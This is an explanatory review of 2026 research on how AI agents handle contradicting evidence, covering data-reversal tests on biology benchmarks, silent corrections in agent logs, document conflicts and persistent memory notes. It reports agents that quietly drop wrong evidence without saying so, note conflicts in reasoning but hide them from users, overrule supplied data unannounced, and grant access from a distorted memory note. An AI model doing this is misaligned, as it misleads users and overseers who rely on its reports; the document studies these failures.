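The models did not appear to discount evidence against their hypotheses. Six of the seven revised the hypothesis every time the results contradicted it, and the seventh, DeepSeek V3, did so in 94% of cases. When the evidence supported the hypothesis, DeepSeek V3 kept it in only 74% of cases. Models also revised too readily when the result couldn't distinguish between the hypotheses, doing so in 5 to 13 of 43 cases.

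However, these models had just received their hypothesis and had not spent 20 experiments pursuing it. Gogleva and colleagues also had models diagnose organisms from the finished log of an earlier session, without suggesting any candidates. Accuracy ranged from 37% to 77%, compared with 9% to 58% when models ran their own experiments on the same organisms. Having no earlier hypothesis to defend may have helped. But nearly all the logs came from Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate of the seven models, so most of the others were also reading better evidence than they would have collected.

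Ríos-García and colleagues have some evidence that an agent's earlier work hinders it. They replayed part of a previous run as though the agent had just done it, then let the agent continue. When the replay included all but the last one or two steps of a failed run, success fell to 12% or less on the spectra and ion tasks but stayed at 40% or more on a machine learning workflow. They conclude that wrong reasoning strongly anchors the agent. A history of dead-end searches had a similar effect on Qwen3-Next in Xiao and Yu's experiments.

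The length of the history can't explain the drop, because replaying most of a successful run improved results. But replaying a failed run also repeats its experiments. In the ion task, this uses up a limited sample, so an agent that recognized the mistake might have been unable to run the right test.

Agents pay much more attention to tool failures that come with an error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) introduced one fault into each of several multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. When the tool returned an error message, six models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number altered by 20% to 60%, they did so in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked correctly. Asking two of the models to check every result made no clear difference.

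This experiment can't show whether agents explained the wrong values away to protect an earlier conclusion. Kraishan first tried to distinguish agents that acknowledged a problem from those that noticed it and explained it away. But his labels often differed from the labelling model's, so he merged the two categories. In most of the disagreements, he had labelled the agent as acknowledging the problem, while the model had labelled it as explaining the problem away.

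### Correct answers and silent corrections

An agent can also abandon a wrong belief without leaving any sign that it held one. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The researchers took runs in which an agent had answered correctly, and either removed one important tool result or replaced it with a misleading or irrelevant one. They then let the agent continue with working tools.

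*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* reports on 3,175 altered runs. Agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5% of the runs judged, and in 54.8% they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. If both figures are shares of the same runs, about five in eight correct answers lacked that acknowledgement. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually did not notice wrong evidence that was fluently written. Depending on the condition, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of runs and Llama 3.3 70B in 71% to 78%.

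The agents may not have revised their beliefs. HotpotQA is an old public dataset, so a model may already know many of the answers and never believe the altered result. Every run was also successful before the result was altered, which makes recovery more likely than on questions the agent finds hard.

Silent recovery can mislead anyone who relies on the agent's log as well as its answer. Suppose an agent is investigating a delay, and a faulty tool reports that the payment service has run out of memory. The agent later correctly traces the delay to the authentication service, but it never writes that the memory reading was wrong. An engineer who reads the log may then spend a day on a memory problem that doesn't exist, and another agent that continues from the log could make the same mistake.

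Research that measures revision from transcripts can miss revisions the agent doesn't state. If an agent correctly stopped relying on a false result without saying so, Ríos-García and colleagues' graphs would show no update. Kraishan likewise counts an agent that notices a fault but doesn't mention it as not having noticed. In his trials, agents recovered about equally often whether or not they had treated the result as a problem (55.6% and 55.7%), but that comparison mixes different kinds of fault. Within each kind, agents counted as noticing the fault recovered more often, though the link weakened when he also accounted for which model was running.

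### Making agents record their beliefs

One response is to make the agent write down every change of belief. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a scaffold for this called the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent registers each hypothesis with a starting probability and a reason for it. To change the probability, it must attach a piece of evidence and explain the change. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at 0.80 or above and as refuted only at 0.20 or below. The scaffold keeps every entry, so the agent can't erase a mistake.

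In a test of the protocol, GPT-5.5 was asked which crystal structures a particular simulation method favours for a family of compounds, and why. In one run, the agent assigned a probability of 0.50 to a textbook explanation based on the atoms' electronic structure, and the evidence lowered it to 0.14. The agent then proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18. Another hypothesis rose from 0.45 to 0.83 and became part of the final answer.

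An agent with the same model and tools but an ordinary planning scaffold recorded no belief updates in three runs, and 83% of its classified steps were tests. The lack of updates was partly by design, since only the other agent also had tools for recording beliefs. The comparison shows that the protocol makes revision visible, but not that it makes conclusions more accurate.

The records also give reason for concern, because across three research questions, every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.70 ended as supported, and none ended below 0.50. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested the hypotheses it rated highly with enough severity. The first explanation is plausible because many of these hypotheses combined or refined earlier ones that already had evidence behind them.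 The second is plausible because if 15 independent hypotheses each have a 0.80 probability of being true, three should be false on average, and the chance that none is false is only 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%.

The agent must also certify a computation's result as trustworthy before it can change a probability, so the agent could protect a hypothesis by rejecting results that contradict it. Because the scaffold would still record the rejected results, an independent reviewer could check whether the agent rejects contrary results more often than equally good supporting ones. Ríos-García and colleagues did not make this comparison in their study.

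The protocol worked less well with weaker models. GPT-5.4-mini left an average of 36% of its hypotheses unresolved. In one of three runs, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached a result to any of them. The protocol is a more demanding scaffold than the two that Ríos-García and colleagues tested. In their study, the scaffold accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in task success, compared with 41.4% for the model's reasoning ability. They conclude that better scaffolds alone won't fix how agents reason.

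*The Little Scientist* (2026) reports that agents prompted only to follow the scientific method wrote hypotheses after seeing the results or rationalized unexpected ones. The researchers therefore made the agent save a numerical range for the expected score before writing any code, and later compare it with the actual score. Recording the range first makes it harder to reinterpret a failed prediction as a success. It may not help an agent that can't work out what its hypothesis predicts, the main weakness Gogleva and colleagues found.

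Training might address the problem more directly. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that published papers leave out most failed experiments and abandoned ideas, so models trained on them don't learn when to give up a hypothesis. This explanation is reasonable but doesn't fit easily with Gogleva and colleagues' test, in which models readily revised their hypotheses when they only had to compare a result with two stated predictions.

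### Newer models

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are now well behind the best models, and results for newer models are mixed. *DISCERN* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 on several aspects of scientific work. GPT-6 Astra scored 91 for handling challenges, Claude Opus 5 scored 84 and GPT-4.1 scored 46. But GPT-6 Astra scored 0 on "moves toward evidence", while Claude Opus 5 scored 62 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 92.

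GPT-6 Astra may have had little to revise, since it scored only 5 for "hypothesis commitment", compared with 81 for Claude Opus 5. But low commitment can't explain all the low scores for moving toward evidence, because GPT-4.1 scored only 36 on that measure despite scoring 68 for commitment.

Models can also reach the same answer with very different amounts of testing. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), agents search for the component of a neural network's internal activity that corresponds to a given concept. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 chose, at nearly the same rate, the component that experts had identified. Opus 5 repeatedly designed tests of that component before accepting or rejecting it, while Sonnet 5 did the opposite.

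Agents may also recognize that their work has failed without trying to fix it. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reviews 64 attempts by nine agents at open research problems, with no time limit and up to five retries. The agents were often too lenient when checking their own work, and some reported a shortfall as a limitation when they could have changed their method or started again. Readers of those reports at least learn that something went wrong, which they would not learn from a silent correction.

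## Do agents follow data that contradict their training?

An agent has often learned the likely answer to a scientific question in training. It can then analyse the data carefully and still give the answer it would have given without the analysis. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Kate Zhang and Yuante Li measured how often this happens by editing the data that agents had to analyse.

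A single run can't show whether an agent's answer depended on the data. Suppose two agents run the same analysis on the same file, produce identical transcripts, and correctly name the gene PECAM1. One would have named a different gene if the file had supported it, while the other would have named PECAM1 whatever the file contained. Even a careful grader couldn't tell them apart without changing the data and running both agents again.

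### One question, four versions of the data

Zhang and Li used 18 multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published studies of gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they chose in advance a statistic that shows which option the data support. They recomputed it after every edit to the data to confirm that the edit had worked.

One question asks which gene "was used to identify endothelial cells" (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7. The statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells. In the original file, PECAM1 has the highest value, and it is also the benchmark's answer.

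The researchers made three more versions of the file. In the first, they only shuffled the cells and genes and renamed the samples, which leaves the supported answer unchanged. In the second, they deleted PECAM1. In the third, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so the data supported PAX7. They also removed traces of the edits, because an agent in an early test had discovered a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file.

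All 16 runs on this question gave PECAM1 for the original and shuffled files. The table shows the results for the other two files. Biomni is a biomedical agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 5 here.

| Agent | Runs | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | PECAM1, with a report that the data did not support an answer | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
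| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Biomni | 1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

After the deletion, Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" and chose it anyway as "the only option left".

Zhang and Li's main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA), counts a correct answer only if the agent also passes two further tests. When the evidence is missing, it must change its answer or say that the data can't decide. When the evidence points the other way, it must switch to the newly supported answer. In symbols,

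$$\text{EGA} = P\big[\,a(E) = c \ \text{ and } \ \big(a(E_w) \neq a(E) \text{ or } \text{flag}(E_w)\big) \ \text{ and } \ a(E_r) = c'\,\big]$$

Here *a* is the agent's answer, *c* is the benchmark's answer, and *c′* is the answer that the reversed data support. *E*, *E_w* and *E_r* are the original, withdrawn and reversed data, and "flag" means the agent said the data could not support an answer. Only Haiku's three runs qualify on the tendon question, so EGA is 3/16 (19%), although accuracy is 100%.

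### High accuracy, weaker grounding

Across all 18 questions, the three Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% with only the question and some background on the study. Their EGA was 41%. They followed reversed data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Chance variation can't explain this, because answers to the shuffled files matched the original answers 98% of the time, as often as two runs on the same file matched each other.

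The results for withdrawn data are harder to interpret. The Claude models still earned 77% of the available credit after the evidence for the right answer was removed. But Opus's reasoning about the missing gene was sound. The question implies that one of the four genes is correct, and the other three are well-known markers of other cell types, so PECAM1 was the best answer available.

When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer", agents chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn data and never with intact data. Credit for the original answer with withdrawn data fell from 77% to 31%. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from forcing agents to choose an answer, which also lowers EGA because EGA requires a reaction to the missing evidence. Reversed data provide a cleaner test because they support one of the options. With the extra option,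 credit for the original answer on reversed data fell only from 30% to 21%.

Agents followed reversed data more often when meaningless codes replaced the gene names. The table gives fuller results for the Claude models on the ten questions tested this way.

| | Real gene names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
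| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

With the codes, the agents' accuracy without data fell to near chance, so the codes had removed most of their useful prior knowledge. Accuracy with the data barely changed.

These estimates are rough because there were few questions. For Opus 5.5, the 95% interval for following reversed data runs from 39% to 80%. Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate model but had the highest EGA, at 56%, while Sonnet 5 answered everything correctly and had an EGA of 31%. That ordering could be due to chance. Haiku also got credit for changing its answer after data were withdrawn without saying that anything was missing. Under a stricter version of EGA that requires the agent to say something is missing, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

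### Is it reasonable to distrust the data?

A biologist who found PAX7 marking blood vessel cells would suspect a mistake in the file. Suppose that before seeing the file, the odds are 10,000:1 that the real marker is PECAM1 rather than PAX7. If PAX7 were the marker, 95% of files would have this pattern, and if it weren't, a labelling mistake would produce the same pattern in one file out of 500. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.002 = 475, which lowers the odds on PECAM1 to about 21:1. An ideal observer would still be about 95% confident that PECAM1 is the marker.

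It would also be right about the file, since the researchers had in effect swapped two labels. In another question, they swapped the values of the gene RHO between the rod and cone cells of the retina. Sonnet 5 noticed that RHO was far more active in cones, decided almost correctly that the column "looks mis-annotated", and answered rods from its knowledge of biology. The wording of the tendon question is also a problem, because it asks which marker a published study "used", and editing the file can't change that.

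Zhang and Li reply that in most runs where the agent kept its original answer, it never mentioned a conflict. They add that agents followed biologically ordinary reversals, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, in only 67% of runs.

The second reply rests on very few questions. The 67% figure matches the average for the seven questions about cell proportions, and Zhang and Li acknowledge that two of those allow another defensible analysis. On the remaining five, the Claude models followed the reversed data in every run for four questions and in no run for the fifth. These results are little evidence that the models are generally reluctant to accept ordinary-looking data.

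The first reply is stronger, mainly as a criticism of how the agents reported their work. Someone who gives an agent a file expects the answer to come from that file, so an agent that overrules it should say so. The agents did hint at this, since only 13% of runs that kept the original answer claimed that the data fully supported it, compared with 84% of runs that followed the reversal. But they show little sign of having investigated. The median run took 38 seconds on reversed data and 30 on the original. An agent that suspected swapped labels could have checked whether other well-known genes were also in the wrong place. Many of the answers may have been reasonable, but the agents seldom did the checks or gave the explanations that would justify them.

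Hiding the gene names doesn't settle the question, because an ideal observer that knew nothing about the genes would also follow the file. A better test is whether prior knowledge changes how an agent carries out the analysis. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four agents 20,000 synthetic health records and asked whether an exposure causes throat cancer. Yang kept the numbers the same but called the exposure alcohol in some runs and COVID-19 vaccination in others. All four agents had earlier rated alcohol as the more likely cause.

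In one version of the data the exposure was harmful, and in another it had no effect. In both, the right analysis left out clinic visits and medication recorded after the exposure, because the exposure might have caused them. Including them hid the harm in the first version and made the exposure look harmful in the second. The table shows how often each agent's preferred analysis included them.

| Agent | Harmful, called alcohol | Harmful, called vaccine | No effect, called alcohol | No effect, called vaccine |
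|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and GLM-5.2 made the mistake more often for vaccines than for alcohol in the version where it hid harm, and the reverse in the version where it created harm. An agent might legitimately think that clinic visits mean something different after a vaccination, but that would not explain the reversal, because it would push the agent's choice in the same direction in both versions. Opus fits the pattern only in the version where the mistake hid harm. Yang calls the evidence suggestive, which seems right since only two of the four agents show the full reversal.

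Choosing an analysis by its result is worse than distrusting a file, because it counts prior knowledge twice. A doctor who already doubts that vaccines cause cancer will treat the agent's finding of no harm as independent support, even though the same doubt led the agent to it. The agent should run the right analysis, report the estimate of harm and then explain why it may be wrong. Clearer instructions only partly fixed the problem. After Yang specified which effect to estimate and labelled the later measurements as post-exposure, the share of runs in which GLM-5.2 found harm from the vaccine rose from 12% to 46%, whereas it always found harm from alcohol.

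### Graders that penalize following the data

BAISBench compares each answer with a fixed key, so an agent that follows reversed data gets no credit. This is partly an artefact of the experiment, since benchmark designers don't normally reverse their data, but it can also happen with unedited data. Zhang and Li found 22 BAISBench questions that could be decided with a statistic, and in four of them the original data did not support the benchmark's answer. They excluded those four from their tests. An agent that followed the data on such a question could score lower than one that remembered the published conclusion.

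Language models that judged the transcripts did about as poorly as the benchmark at rewarding runs that followed the data. Zhang and Li gave Opus 5.5 each question, the benchmark's answer and a shortened transcript, and asked it to score the work. They then took pairs of runs on reversed data, one that had followed the data and one that had not, and calculated how often the first scored higher, counting ties as half. A judge that rewards following the evidence would get close to 1. Opus got 0.12, GPT-5.6 Sol got 0.10, and the benchmark got 0.11.

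The judges didn't know that anyone had changed the data, so trusting the benchmark's answer was understandable. However, they were also lenient when an agent admitted that it had no evidence. After the researchers deleted the gene TMPRSS2, Sonnet 5 described its answer as "a low-confidence extrapolation" that drew on prior knowledge. The benchmark gave it full credit, and the Opus judge gave it 6 out of 10. When told that matching the key was not enough and that unsupported answers must score low, the judge gave the same answer 2. These instructions also raised Opus's score on the paired comparison to about 0.82.

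A judge's own knowledge can also interfere with applying the reference answer it is supposed to use. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines judges whose beliefs conflict with that answer.

Strict numerical grading can also hide good use of evidence. On a problem from another benchmark (GeneBench-Pro), Opus 5.5 had to estimate a difference between two groups. It answered 1.87, and when the researchers swapped the groups, it answered −1.87. The correct values were 2.40 and −2.40, so both answers fell outside the permitted error and scored zero, the same score that an agent that ignored the swap would have received.

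### When a document contradicts the model

The biology results might suggest that models generally cling to what they learned in training. Research on written documents mostly points the other way.

In early experiments, models often ignored passages in which researchers had replaced a name, such as one claiming that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that these passages were too incoherent to believe, so they had ChatGPT write fluent passages supporting a wrong answer. On questions about well-known and obscure facts, ChatGPT then kept its own answer in only 3.7% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.9%, excluding cases where the model chose neither answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) also attributes the difference between the early and later results to the quality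 of the evidence.

When Xie and colleagues added a passage supporting the model's original answer, the two models kept that answer more often, in 43.0% and 65.4% of cases. The researchers call this confirmation bias, but the label is doubtful. If two equally convincing passages cancel out, an ideal observer keeps its earlier answer every time. By that standard, both models kept their answers too rarely.

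Models can accept very implausible documents. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) replaced the treatments in reports of real clinical trials with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. Nine models mostly answered as if the trials were genuine. In one response, a model reinterpreted a SIM card as some flat and possibly absorbable material. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, altering the treatment raised no model's rate of answering "uncertain" by more than 13 percentage points on average.

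These questions were about the outcome "given these studies", so a model that reported the studies' results answered correctly, but it should have included a warning. The tendon question was about the world, or at least about a published paper. Such differences in wording may partly explain why agents seem to resist contrary evidence in one experiment and accept it too easily in another. Another possible reason is that an agent can read the conclusion in a document but has to analyze a data file to reach one, and it may treat its own analysis as unreliable.

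Amirshahi (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, found that documents written to mislead could reduce models' agreement with the correct answer on health questions to nearly zero. Adding one helpful document to an otherwise misleading set improved their answers substantially.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, made sure that models knew the right answer before giving them false documents that contradicted it. They tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, with documents on psychology, economics and health. On multiple-choice questions, the models usually adopted the document's answer, and only about a third of responses mentioned a conflict. When the models wrote longer responses to realistic requests, they flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most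 plausible ones, which users are also least likely to catch.

On the multiple-choice questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the explanation they gave the user. This omission is a problem whether a model follows the data or its training, because the user can get a confident answer with no sign that the two disagreed.

### Which source to believe

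How much a document should change a model's answer depends on who wrote it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting details about fictional people, places and organizations, so the models had no relevant knowledge from training. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference, even though the repetition added no evidence. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), Luo, Rath and colleagues attached false claims to 10,932 medical questions and reported that changing a claim's stated origin changed how often it misled models.

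*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) found a similar effect of repetition with web documents on controversial questions. Paraphrases of a single opposing document changed Llama 3.1 70B's answer in 69.8% of cases, compared with 62.9% for distinct opposing documents. Naphade also asked the model which document had influenced it most, then checked by removing documents one at a time. The model was right on only 26% of questions.

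Naphade also concludes that larger models change their beliefs less, but the evidence for this is weak. The measure of belief change should average the size of each change, regardless of direction. However, the value reported for Llama, 0.0074, almost exactly matches the difference between its average probability of "yes" before and after reading. Changes in opposite directions cancel out in that difference, so it can be small even though Llama reversed 12.1% of its answers.

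A model may also identify the better source without favouring its report. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) showed models two conflicting reports along with each source's record of past accuracy, then swapped the records. If nothing else favours either report, the swap should change which one a model chooses. GPT-6 Sol always identified the better source, and the swap shifted its choices by 100 percentage points. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on its choices. GPT-5.4 also always identified the better source, but the swap shifted its choices by 6.3 points. It did respond strongly to whether reports came from independent evidence.

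Some models can apply this knowledge when a prompt explains how. Zhang and colleagues gave two other Qwen models an organized record of the evidence, then added a principle for weighing it. The principle increased the effect of swapping the sources' records by 39.2 points in one model and 47.2 in the other, though it added no new facts about the sources.

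## What happens once a conclusion is stored in memory?

The agents in the gene experiments could see the data when they answered. But an agent that resumes a task days later may have only a note of the conclusion from an earlier session. If someone has since discredited the evidence behind that conclusion, the agent may be unable to tell from the note.

### From conversation to note

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how agent memory usually works. The system extracts information from past conversations and saves it as short notes. When a new request arrives, it looks for notes with a related meaning and puts them into the context window along with the request.

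Each step can lose information. Suppose an agent is investigating slow checkouts:

| When | Text |
|---|---|
| Monday, in conversation | "Monitor M7 shows the payment service at 97% memory. That's one reading and I haven't checked authentication, but payment is probably the cause." |
| Monday, saved note | "The payment service causes the checkout delays." |
| Thursday, message from an engineer | "Monitor M7 was faulty all week. Ignore its readings." |

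If the agent began at 0.50 and the reading was nine times as likely under a payment fault, its confidence rose to 0.90 on Monday and should return to 0.50 on Thursday. An agent that starts on Friday with only the note can't work this out, even if it also reads the engineer's message, because nothing connects the note to the monitor. The students who misjudged their skill at telling real suicide notes from fake ones knew which belief the false feedback was about. This agent doesn't, so it would keep a discredited conclusion even though it hadn't discounted any evidence.

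Caveats are often lost when a conclusion is stored in memory. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 55% of notes drawn from conversational hearsay lost words that showed how reliable the claim was, such as "reportedly" or "unconfirmed", compared with 7% of notes drawn from business email. The paper attributes this to developers tuning memory systems to use fewer words, since hedges seem the easiest to drop. In an example from *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), a memory system rewrote a casual, hedged remark as a confident statement of fact with a date attached, and an agent relied on it to grant unauthorized access.

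A note can also keep an agent from finding contrary evidence. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of a note that an online service failed. An agent that reads the note is less likely to try the service again, so it may never learn that the service now works.

### Notes about what the user believes

Xiang and colleagues tested seven memory systems with two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The stored items were the user's beliefs and preferences, not the agent's conclusions. In one task, the user says something misleading in one conversation, for example that their school taught them the Great Wall is visible from space, and later asks a factual question.

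DeepSeek answered 74% of these questions correctly without any memory, 62% when it could read the whole earlier conversation, and between 56% and 63% with the memory systems. Most of the loss therefore came from having the user's remark in the context window, and storing it as a note made little further difference.

In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent decides what to save, but what it stores is again the user's claim. The researchers ran the benchmark's 1,600 tasks with 16 models on two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a user makes a dubious claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then erase the conversation and ask three neutral questions in a new chat, so the claim can carry over only through notes the agent chose to write.

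In one task, the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and called the alternative "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saved this as the user's preferred method. When the user asked in a new chat for a decluttering guide for clients, the agent told the clients to catalogue every item.

Mao and colleagues mainly measure downstream failure, which is how often the later answers still rely on the claim. The rate was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. The second figure is high because models sometimes give answers that agree with the claim even if they were never shown it.

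The agents chose what to save, so some of the gap may reflect which models and claims ended up in each group. A model that readily saves dubious claims may also be more likely to agree with them even without saving them. The gap was still 28.4 points between runs on the same task and 25.3 points between runs with the same model and framework, but neither comparison controls for task, model and framework together. Deleting the note from a random half of the runs would better isolate its effect.

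Newer models fail less often. In the latest generation of four model families, the downstream failure rate was 16.8% without a saved claim and 40.8% with one. For their predecessors, the rates were 47.3% and 75.9%. Mao and colleagues stress that saving a claim more than doubles the newer models' failure rate, but the increase is slightly smaller in percentage points than it was for the older models (24.0 versus 28.6).

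The saved notes also left out caveats. In 38.8% of runs, the note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it, and in 25.0% it omitted that the claim came from the user.

### Notes about the agent's own work

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, studied conclusions that models wrote themselves. In each of 256 invented scenarios, an agent regularly performs a task with one of two tools, and a log of a few hundred runs shows that one tool is clearly more reliable. In the most informative condition, the agent had just used the more reliable tool, which had failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and the log and chose a tool for the next run.

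One more failure should hardly matter, because if the better tool had succeeded in 270 of 300 runs, its success rate would only fall from 90.0% to 89.7%. Yet across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4% after reading an irrelevant note. The lesson added nothing to the evidence the new session already had, so this result is good evidence that a stored conclusion can sometimes outweigh better evidence, even when the model has both.

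The effect was 18.1 percentage points when the log didn't include a statement that failures were independent, and 4.2 points when it did. Without that statement, an agent could reasonably suspect that the better tool was currently broken, but agents given the irrelevant note had information about the same failure and rarely switched. The effect also varied widely across models, reaching 35 points in one, while the results for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and three others ruled out an effect of 10 points or more. Each model read only lessons it had written, so the experiment can't show whether it mattered who wrote them.

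*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) reports a more extreme example from older agents. In the logs it examined, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a reflection after each failed attempt at a simulated household task. In 16 tasks where it kept writing nearly the same reflection, none of the 121 reflections mentioned the right object, although the agent saw the correct task at every attempt. When it had to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

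The false notes may not have caused most of the failures. Without memory, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt but did not solve the other 14 in ten attempts. A count of exactly zero is also surprising, so it would be worth checking whether the logs were matched to the right tasks.

### Beliefs that drift as text accumulates

A model's view can also change during a long session, before anything is stored in memory. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models answered a question, completed a long task and then answered the same question again. After a debate about a moral dilemma or a safety question, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9%. After models read long political texts, the rate ranged from 6.7% for gpt-oss-120b to 27.2% for Grok 4.

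Geng and colleagues also had models choose between actions that implied a position. GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases after a debate. In one-sided persuasion, stated positions mostly changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on.

These results don't suggest that models cling to their positions, nor do they show that models respond well to evidence. Nobody knows how far a good argument about a moral dilemma should move a model. Geng and colleagues also chose safety questions on which two models had disagreed, and models may easily change their answers to such borderline questions. They measured shifts by comparing an answer given without context to one given after the task, so they didn't test what happens when a model can see its earlier answer. *BeliefShift* (2026) is designed to separate changes that follow evidence from changes that follow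 conversational pressure.

### Correcting a stored fact

Suppose the agent in the checkout example had saved the monitor reading and its conclusion, and the engineer's correction is now in memory too. The agent may still blame the payment service because it doesn't retrieve the correction. Or it may retrieve both the reading and the correction but rely on the reading. Or it may accept that the reading was wrong but still rely on the conclusion it drew from that reading.

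Xiang and colleagues record what each memory system retrieved, so they can separate the first two failures. In one of their tasks, the user changes a preference and the agent has to follow the new one. The table shows Qwen3-8B's results, with accuracy in brackets.

| Memory system | Retrieved only the old preference | Retrieved only the new one | Retrieved both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightMem | 71% of cases (12%) | 1% (0%) | 24% (35%) |
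| A-Mem | 1% (25%) | 0.3% (0%) | 99% (24%) |
| Mem0 | 4% (0%) | 28% (53%) | 67% (26%) |

LightMem usually failed to retrieve the correction. A-Mem almost always retrieved both the outdated and the corrected version, but the agent followed the outdated one in about 65% of all cases. Accuracy depends heavily on the model that reads the notes. With A-Mem, it was 73% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 24% for Qwen3-8B.

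*Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) also separates retrieval from reading, by testing a model with exactly the right evidence. It uses 56 short histories, some with valid updates and some with unreliable ones that the agent should reject. Gemini 3 Flash answered 93% of questions correctly when it received only the relevant sessions, but 42% to 88% when it relied on one of six memory systems. In this test, most of the errors with the weaker systems therefore arose before the model read the evidence.

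Marking a fact as revoked doesn't reliably keep it out of an agent's context window. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) found that none of the five memory systems it examined enforced revocation in every case. Ordinary searches returned revoked policies, and agents acted on them.

A retraction made in conversation may fail simply because the agent never saves it. Mao and colleagues had users take back their claims before the new chat began. For MiniMax-M3 on Hermes-Agent, this lowered the downstream failure rate only from 36.3% to 33.6% on questions in the same domain. Asking the agent to edit its note lowered the rate to 30.3%, and telling it to treat all its notes as unverified lowered it to 27.8%. They didn't record whether the remaining failures occurred because the correction was missing or because the agent read it and ignored it.

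Models find it harder to apply a correction that is only implied. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark implies that an earlier one is out of date. For example, a user who has given Seattle as their home might later talk about getting the electricity and water connected in a Portland flat they have just moved into. When both remarks concerned the same fact, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the change in 92% of cases if asked directly. It accounted for the change in 71% of ordinary requests, but only 30% of requests that assumed the old fact was still true.

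But some of the evidence in these scenarios is weak. In one, the agent is expected to infer that a user no longer lives in Portland because the user found a bark scorpion in their boot during relentless dry heat. The user could just as well be travelling, so an agent that kept the old address would not clearly be wrong.

### Conclusions that outlast a corrected fact

The third failure, in which the stored item is the agent's own conclusion, is closest to belief perseverance. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests it most directly. Agents received facts about invented companies and ports, answered yes-or-no questions and saved their answers. The researchers later replaced the false facts with true ones. Accuracy on questions affected by an outdated answer was 90.7% if that answer stayed in memory and 99.6% if the researchers removed it.

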